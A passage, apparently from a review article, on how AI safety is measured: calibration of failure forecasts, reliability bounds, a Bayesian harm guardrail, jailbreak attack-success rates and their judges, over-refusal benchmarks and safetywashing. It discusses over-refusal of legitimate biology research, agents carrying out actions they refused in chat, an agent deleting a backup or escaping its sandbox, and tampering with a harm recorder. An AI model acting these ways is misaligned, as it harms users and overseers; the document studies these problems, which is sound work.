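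This is much closer to a safety claim than the calibration error of a cat classifier, because an engineer knows what the 85% refers to and can check it against what the car does. But a low calibration error doesn't mean that the predictor catches most failures. When the racing-car predictor with an ECE of 0.009 had to give a yes-or-no answer, it labeled 54% of the unsafe cases safe. Predictors that first forecast the future scene and then classified it still missed about 35%. Mao and colleagues conclude that forecasting a probability is better than forecasting a label when the future is this uncertain. This makes sense, since a controller could slow the car down at a 40% risk of leaving the track, while a yes-or-no predictor might report "safe". Their experiments measure forecast quality, though, not how many crashes a controller would avoid by using the forecasts.

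The results also depend heavily on the type of image. The component that classifies racing-car images as safe or unsafe missed 0.4% of unsafe scenes in normal images, but 53% in a set that the forecasting step had distorted. A method that adjusts the component to each new image without labels cut the second miss rate to 7%.

Mao and colleagues rely on the error bounds to warn of unfamiliar driving situations, where they expect the bounds to widen. However, the validation data fix the width for each bin in advance, so an unfamiliar scene that gets a confident forecast gets the same range as a familiar one, and the 95% guarantee doesn't apply to the unfamiliar scene.

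The method works only if danger is visible in the images, so it can't detect hidden stresses in an aircraft's structure. It also needs many examples of failure. The experiments used mostly simulators, partly because real-world driving data rarely contain enough violations.

### The forecaster that never warns

When harm is rare, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without ever giving a warning. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are harmful, and a forecaster gives every case a 0.1% chance of harm. Its ECE and ECD are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.0010, which looks very good. But it gives the 100 harmful cases the same forecast as the other 99,900.

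Another forecaster picks out 1,000 cases, 90 of them harmful, and gives each a 9% chance of harm. It gives every other case a chance of about 0.01%. Reviewers could check the 1,000 cases and catch 90% of the harm. This forecaster's ECE is also zero, and its Brier score is 0.0009. The two measures barely distinguish a useful alarm from a useless one, so a paper about rare harms also needs to report how many harmful cases the system catches and how many false alarms it raises.

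In *Trust, or Don't Predict*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) also criticize averages, warning that a model can misclassify cancerous tumours with 99% confidence and still have a low ECE. They propose scores that reward confident correct answers and penalize confident mistakes, and call one of them a sound basis for assessing systems in safety-critical domains. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because their real-world test data were handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects.

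The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model makes 500 predictions with 91% confidence, all correct, and 500 with 99% confidence, of which 90% are correct. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero, even though the model's most confident predictions are wrong ten times as often as their confidence implies. Splitting the bin at 0.95 raises the ECE to 0.09.

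*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) found that the choice of how to measure calibration error can change which method looks best. On ImageNet photographs, a standard correction cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%). When the error was measured separately for each category of object, the same correction cut it only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%). Another correction did best on the measure by category but had a worse ECE than the uncorrected model. ECE in its usual form also covers only the model's top answer, although a doctor may care a lot about the second most likely disease.

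### The rule of three

Even a perfect choice of bins can't make up for a lack of failures to count. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials without a failure. A system with that failure rate would still complete 10,000 trials without a failure about one time in 20, and if people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 300 times a day. A single failure in the 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

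The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A tester learns much less from 10,000 rewordings of the same request than from 10,000 different requests. And the tester has to recognize every failure, which is easy when a car leaves the track and harder when medical advice is subtly bad.

### Why testing can't confirm one failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because some aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

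In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

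Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle inputs infrequently but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They thought this would rarely help with the systems they cared about, such as flight controls that handle ten or more inputs a second.

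Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see the program run for a billion, or start with very strong reasons to trust it.

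A developer's good record isn't enough to show that its next system will be reliable. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Testing the system under excess load also adds little evidence. Software can fail on an ordinary-looking combination of inputs after handling much heavier loads, whereas a bridge that survives twice its normal load should be safe under normal traffic.

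Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject later citations that treat this work as setting a fixed limit. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. Littlewood and Strigini also object to people who use the difficulty of measuring reliability as an excuse not to try. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measurement is often impractical but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, where merely following a standard could mean missing chances to reduce risk.

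### A Bayesian bound on harm

An alternative to waiting for failures is to ask which plausible theories of the world predict one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that does this before each action. The system gives every theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive, which produces a posterior probability. Each theory also predicts how likely the proposed action is to cause harm. For example:

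| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 6.2%, so a system that tolerates a 10% risk would allow the action. But the average could be badly wrong if theory C is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, they keep A, B and C, so the estimated risk is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action.

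Their theorem says that if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, however long the system runs. The data can change over time and depend on the system's own actions.

The condition on α is strict, especially when the true theory has a low prior probability. If that prior were 10%, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.005. The guardrail would then have to take theory D into account, and the estimated risk would rise to 90%. If the prior were one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and almost any theory that predicts harm could block an action.

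In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept the agent safe but earned it little. With α near 1, the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories, but the theorem gives no guarantee when α exceeds 1/1,024.

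The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list. For independent data, a similar result holds for the theories closest to the truth, but the closest theory could still be wrong about harm. The system needs information about what counts as harm, and good estimates of the posterior probabilities, which are very hard to compute for a realistic set of theories.

Bengio and colleagues raise another problem themselves. The theories "this signal means that harm occurred" and "this signal means that the system recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data can separate them. If somebody tampers with the recorder, the new data will fit the second theory better, even though it is the wrong one. Their partial answer is that a cautious enough guardrail keeps both theories until someone tries to tamper, and can block the first attempt if tampering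 counts as harm under the true theory.

A forum post about the work, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, addresses the objection that trustworthy harm estimates would require solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the open problem of getting an AI to report what it really knows. The poster agrees, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". Another post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, asks whether anyone can ensure that the theorem's conditions hold without assuming the safety it is supposed to establish. This looks difficult for the recorder, because the guardrail has to rely on the recorder's own data to prevent tampering.

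Neural networks would probably have to estimate the probabilities, which creates a further risk. The announcement for a seminar on *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* raises the question of whether training could leave loopholes that make harm look less likely than it is. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions might find these loopholes, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. In a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio defends the approach by arguing that current safety tests are useful but one-sided. The rule of three supports this argument but doesn't make the theorem's assumptions easier to meet.

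A more recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), requires more than calibration. Its predictor approximates the same kind of posterior and is "honest", meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The predictor's answers must depend only on its prior, its class of models and its data, and not on the effects of those answers. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A forecaster that caused bank runs by announcing a 90% chance of them would be perfectly calibrated if nine out of ten of those banks then had runs. A separate layer decides whether to release each answer, withhold it or check it against a guardrail first.

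The paper offers semi-formal arguments that such a predictor would be accurate and that its released answers would be safe. Both arguments rely on the predictor closely approximating the true posterior. Researchers can test its calibration on held-out questions whose answers they know, but they have no such answers for catastrophes that have never happened.

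## Behavioural tests: refusal rates and attack success rates

Language models answer in free text, so when one replies to a request for help with a crime, somebody has to decide whether the reply counts as harmful. The refusal rate and the attack success rate both depend on that decision.

### From a set of requests to a percentage

A tester starts with n requests that the model ought to decline, P₁ to Pₙ, and fixes the model's settings. These include the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model answers every request, and a judge J gives each answer a 1 if the attacker got what they wanted and a 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average:

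(1/n) · Σ J(answerᵢ, Pᵢ)

The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that get an answer a judge marks as harmful. If 12 of 400 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 3%. In a jailbreak test, the tester first turns each request into a jailbreak. The refusal rate is calculated the same way, except that the judge looks for answers that decline the request.

The judge can be simple. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of a reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and "sorry". Its developers checked by hand that their list caught every refusal by the models they tested. On other data, the same search would count "Sorry for the wait, here is the recipe" as a refusal and would miss a refusal that began with a few friendly words.

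Refusal rates and attack success rates don't add up to 100% because vague or evasive answers count towards neither, so the two measures can rank systems differently. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of direct requests and explicitly refused 46.0%, so at least 51% of its answers were neither. For DrugAgent, a science agent built on the same model, the figures were 1.3% and 8.7%. The agent looks much less safe than the plain model by refusal rate but slightly safer by attack success rate.

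### How refusal came to stand for safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recounts that early safety tests for language models used fixed sets of prompts, along with classifiers that detected toxic content. Researchers later began using language models as judges.

Meanwhile, developers were training chatbots to refuse certain requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's earlier policy on crime as effectively binary in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The model refused outright if a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to it. They consider this appropriate for the first version of GPT-4 in 2023, which couldn't reason about a policy before answering.

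Developers thus trained models to refuse, and refusals were also easy to detect, so they made a convenient test. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies now equate safety with refusing harmful prompts. This differs greatly from the engineers' definition of safety. A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have helped somebody do damage and they couldn't easily have got the same help elsewhere.

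### What does a rate estimate?

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The percentages describe what happened in the study. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and assumes that survival is the right thing to compare, whatever the side effects or cost.

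In the same way, an attack success rate is useful mainly as an estimate of something beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues define this underlying quantity with a threat model in three parts:

- a success criterion s, which states exactly what kind of answer counts as undesirable;
- a distribution D of harmful goals that attackers might have;
- conditions C, such as how many tries attackers get and what they know about the model.

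The quantity α is the probability that an attack succeeds when its goal is drawn from a distribution D, success is defined by a standard s, and the attack runs under conditions C. A test uses a list of requests in place of D and a judge in place of s. Two models' measured rates support a claim about which model is safer if their α's are worth comparing and the tests measure both validly. Confidence intervals can't show that either requirement is met, because they account only for sampling error.

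Test conditions alone can change a model's attack success rate several-fold. Cisco, which sells security products, tested closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying over several messages. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. A company that published its own single-message rate beside a rival's conversation rate would be comparing two different quantities.

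Attack success rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original rates may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor estimates of what a determined attacker could do.

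### A 1% chance, 50 times

The number of tries is easy to overlook. Suppose that each harmful request has a 1% chance of success per try, because the model's answers vary at random. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

The same model can have an attack success rate of 1% if a tester makes each request once, and 39.5% if the tester makes it 50 times and counts the attack as successful when any answer is harmful.

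The success rate over 50 tries can't be calculated from the average rate for one try without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If 1% of requests always succeed and the other 99% never do, the rate is 1% for one try and still 1% for 50. When a paper reports only the average single-try rate, readers can therefore learn almost nothing from it about the risk from a persistent attacker.

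Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack far more tries than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established attack. But the new attack generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the established attack generated only one. With a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but this comparison can't show that it is.

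In their own experiment with Llama 2, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with the temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave more requests a small chance of success where they had almost none, and a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

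They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak. At a very high temperature, 83% of them got at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful within 50 tries. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 tries and a different judge. Many of the others scored below 60%. A paper that presents a new jailbreak should therefore show that the jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

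### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote those 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but even without an attack, 31% to 52% of them succeeded on the first try, depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Chu and colleagues reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and concluded that jailbreaks were defeating an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that plainly broke no rule. A model that answers harmless questions gets a high attack success rate on such a test, and a better judge would not correct this if it only checks whether the model complied.

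### When the judge is wrong

Even with good requests and a fixed number of tries, the judge makes mistakes. Let TPR be the share of true successes that it catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected rate is then

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Even a judge that seems accurate can distort low attack success rates. If a judge catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures, a model with a true rate of 1% has a reported rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 ≈ 3.9%. A model with a true rate of 2% has a reported rate of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 ≈ 4.7%. The second model's true rate is twice the first's, but its reported rate is only about a fifth higher. For the first model, 77% of the reported successes are false alarms, and a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 3%.

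If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the true rates of 1% and 2%, but only if the judge's error rates are exact. If the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of failed attacks instead of 3%, the estimate for the safer model drops from 1% to 0.4%. The tester needs to know the judge's error rates more precisely when the true rate is lower.

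False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries, even if nobody means to cheat. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attacker who tries each request 50 times against a perfectly safe model will get at least one false success on 78% of requests. Some attacks also use the judge's verdicts to search for better prompts, which may lead them to answers that the judge wrongly flags but that wouldn't help a criminal.

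*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for such errors in 6,642 answers that four open models gave under attack. An automated judge had flagged every answer as harmful, but human labellers rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other widely used judges averaged only slightly better than a coin flip. These answers were harder to judge than ordinary ones, because the researchers deliberately left out everything the first judge had cleared, including most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the judges did badly on the flagged answers, which are the ones that an attack success rate counts as successes.

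The judge's errors matter most when they differ between models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The reported success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, and the second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

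Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one set of published results, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

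A judge can also make models look safer than they are. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the automated judge for a public leaderboard by the research nonprofit FAR.AI with human labels on 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones as successful. They report the errors by model and argue that these don't affect comparisons. However, all 246 successful attacks in the sample were on Gemini and Grok models, so the judge's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown.

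### Refusing harmless requests

Because a model can get a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) separates two probabilities:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

XSTest, an early test for over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, those that were safer on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *SafeSearch* (2025) notes that the Claude 3 models in that study refused over 90% of such prompts. It also found that some of the refusals counted on OR-Bench were debatable. In one case, the judge recorded a refusal when an agent declined part of a request but offered safe ways to get a similar visual effect.

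*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures over-refusal of biologists' requests. It contains 47 sets of three research tasks that differ only in the target. In one set, the three tasks are to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues measure whether models refuse the right prompts using Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting risky prompts. Half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest tasks, which a yes-or-no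 count of refusals doesn't record.

Scoring models by J assumes that they should refuse the risky prompts, which isn't obvious here. A protein that binds a toxin could be the start of a treatment, and Weidener and colleagues say it is an open question whether such refusals prevent misuse or mainly obstruct research. Their data also suggest that a refusal rate may reflect the company's interface rather than the model. Almost all (99.8%) of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the interface produced them, not the model's own reasoning. The same model might get a very different score behind a different interface.

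### OpenAI's move to safe completions

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that training models to refuse also makes them less safe. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when they phrased the request like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. It had learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise, rather than on the content of its own answer.

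Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train for "safe completions". During training, one program scores each answer's safety s from 0 to 1 against a written policy, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s

Suppose a flat refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, with s = 1 and h = 0.1. It earns 0.1. Full instructions for something dangerous earn 0, because s = 0. A general explanation without the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, so it earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows, or to suggest alternatives if the policy allows none.

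Multiplying the two scores still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A completely helpful answer that breaks the policy slightly (s = 0.7) scores 0.7, more than the safe explanation. The formula strictly enforces the policy only for severe violations, although Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict constraint.

The test of safe completions used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. A controlled comparison covered two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on others. On plainly malicious prompts, its safe answers were more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale, but it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime.

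The remaining failures also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this improvement can't be attributed to the training method alone.

OpenAI designed the policy, the training and most of the grading, so the best check comes from outside reviewers, who rated answers to 2,000 prompts without having seen the policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The safety gain was small, but it came with far fewer flat refusals, so a test that equated refusal with safety would probably have shown a decline.

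### Checking for regressions

Refusal tests are much better at comparing versions of the same model. If a developer uses the same requests, settings and judge before and after an update, α has the same meaning both times. Much of the judge's error then cancels out if the model's style of answering hasn't changed. A jump from 1% to 6% is a good reason to delay a release, even if nobody knows what either number means for the public.

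*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* uses these tests to compare agents for scientific work with the models they are built on. Some agents were less safe than their models, whether they were more or less accurate on hard science questions, so accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. Others were safer. The CACTUS agent, for example, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36% in one automated test.

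MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures a model's "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same judges for both. If 98% of a model's answers are acceptable normally and 80% are acceptable under attack, the gap is 18 percentage points. The consortium presents its benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring, not as a final score.

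Some tests don't need to measure a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that only tries to find examples of bad behaviour. If a model produces even one set of weapon instructions that is confirmed to work, that disproves the claim that its safeguards always hold and gives engineers something specific to fix.

### The price of a jailbreak

If the concern is criminal misuse, it helps to know how much work it takes to jailbreak a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies measures this in time. Testers eventually broke every system, but some models that they could jailbreak in 10 minutes took them 7 hours when tested six months later. The attack success rate would be 100% both times, so it would not show this roughly fortyfold increase in the time needed.

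FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, uses dollars as its unit. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They generated 1,000 candidates by combining known techniques at random, and an expert assembled another 500. They ran a candidate on all 72 requests in an area only if it had passed two smaller tests.

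| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

This comes closer to measuring misuse than a refusal rate does, because it describes a reusable tool and what it takes to get one. A company or government can compare $58 with what the people it worries about could spend. According to the announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attackers whom one model turns away will probably try others, so the weakest widely available model matters most. An average refusal rate over all models would not show how weak that model is.

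The exact prices depend heavily on definitions. For cyberattacks, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $24 if one divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. It costs $206 for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests. Without screening, it costs $954. Timm and colleagues report that the ranking of the models stays the same.

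The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, based on the rule of three, for cases where the search found nothing. It is the same for both unbroken models and for biological threats on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard. It is also an average, so if a random search costs that much, about a quarter of attackers will succeed before spending $4,200.

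Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. They also assumed that attackers already have FAR.AI's tools, and they didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The announcement therefore calls the leaderboard a floor and states that a high price is "not a certificate of safety". A low price supports the firmer conclusion that somebody can defeat the safeguards with known methods that other companies already block.

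### Harm that nobody asked for

All these tests begin with a person asking for something harmful in text. Even when agents receive such requests, the results may not carry over to them, because they act through tools such as email or a database. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models 2,304 prompts in various settings and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it acted. Models carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

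The researchers traced part of this to an internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they chose actions. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four models, mostly by stopping the action altogether, so weak refusal explains only some of the problem.

Refusal tests provide even less information about a model that does damage during ordinary work. Suppose that a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only backup, or that a model under test breaks out of its isolated computer to finish a task. Nobody made a harmful request, so there was nothing to refuse. The total risk per task has two parts:

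P(harm) = P(harmful request) · P(harm | harmful request) + P(ordinary request) · P(harm | ordinary request)

Refusal and jailbreak tests help estimate only P(harm | harmful request). If one task in 10,000 is a harmful request and the model complies with 1% of those, misuse adds a risk of one in a million per task. If the model also causes serious harm in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, those tasks add ten times as much risk. Training the model to refuse every harmful request would remove only about 9% of the total. To measure the other 91%, testers have to give the model ordinary work and the access it would need to cause serious harm.

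## Audits and reviews of safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a method for scoring the answers. Once researchers have tested dozens of models on the same benchmarks, they can look for patterns in the scores. Such an audit can show that a score measures something other than what its name suggests, but it can't show how much harm a model will do.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

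*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines which benchmarks make it possible to present an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, the practice named in its title. For example, a company might train a larger model that does better on a truthfulness benchmark because it knows more facts. The company could announce this as progress on safety even if nobody there had worked on safety.

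The researchers first needed a measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out most, and they used this sum as the capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation in the data, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

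They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark. For n models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean no clear relationship. The study gives correlations as percentages, with higher safety scores always meaning safer:

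| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
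| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ETHICS benchmark correlated more strongly with capability than two capability benchmarks correlated with each other on average (67.5%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied often capture capability.

A benchmark's correlation with accuracy can depend more on its scoring formula than on its subject. On the same general-knowledge questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a root-mean-square version of calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. This is consistent with the Brier score's formula, which rewards accuracy.

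Warnings from a benchmark's developers don't always prevent misuse. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that the text leaves ambiguous. It also includes a second set, in which the text gives the answer, to check reading comprehension. Scores on the second set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented higher scores on it as a safety result.

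### What a correlation with capability leaves open

A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about medicines will probably hurt fewer patients, even if it improved only because it knows more, and that is an improvement in safety under the engineering definition.

Ren and colleagues argue more narrowly that if a problem goes away as models grow, safety researchers can achieve more by working on problems that don't. This is sensible, but it assumes that the trend will continue in future models and that the improvement will come early enough to prevent the harm, and researchers can't establish either by ranking past models.

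WMDP also shows that a benchmark can depend heavily on capability and still matter for safety. It asks questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and a model gets a higher safety score by answering fewer of them correctly, so a company could raise its score by releasing a worse model. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unlikely to help with safetywashing because a company can't raise the score simply by building a bigger model.

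Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality. If a judge graded every answer by tossing a coin, for example, the scores would have almost no correlation with capability or anything else. The paper's advice to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability should therefore also require that the score predict something people care about.

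These results are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The 33.2% correlation for Discrim-Eval has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10% to 65%, so the true correlation could be close to zero or as high as for many capability benchmarks. The interval may also be too narrow, because it treats the models as independent although several came from the same developers.

The paper also calls alignment theory, which derives present research problems from feared future systems, "counterproductive" as a guide for research. Its data can't support this claim. The evidence includes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where scores reflect which answers people prefer. The finding that people prefer more capable chatbots has little bearing on whether a future system might pursue goals nobody intended. The finding is a better argument against using preference scores to measure alignment.

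### The choice of models

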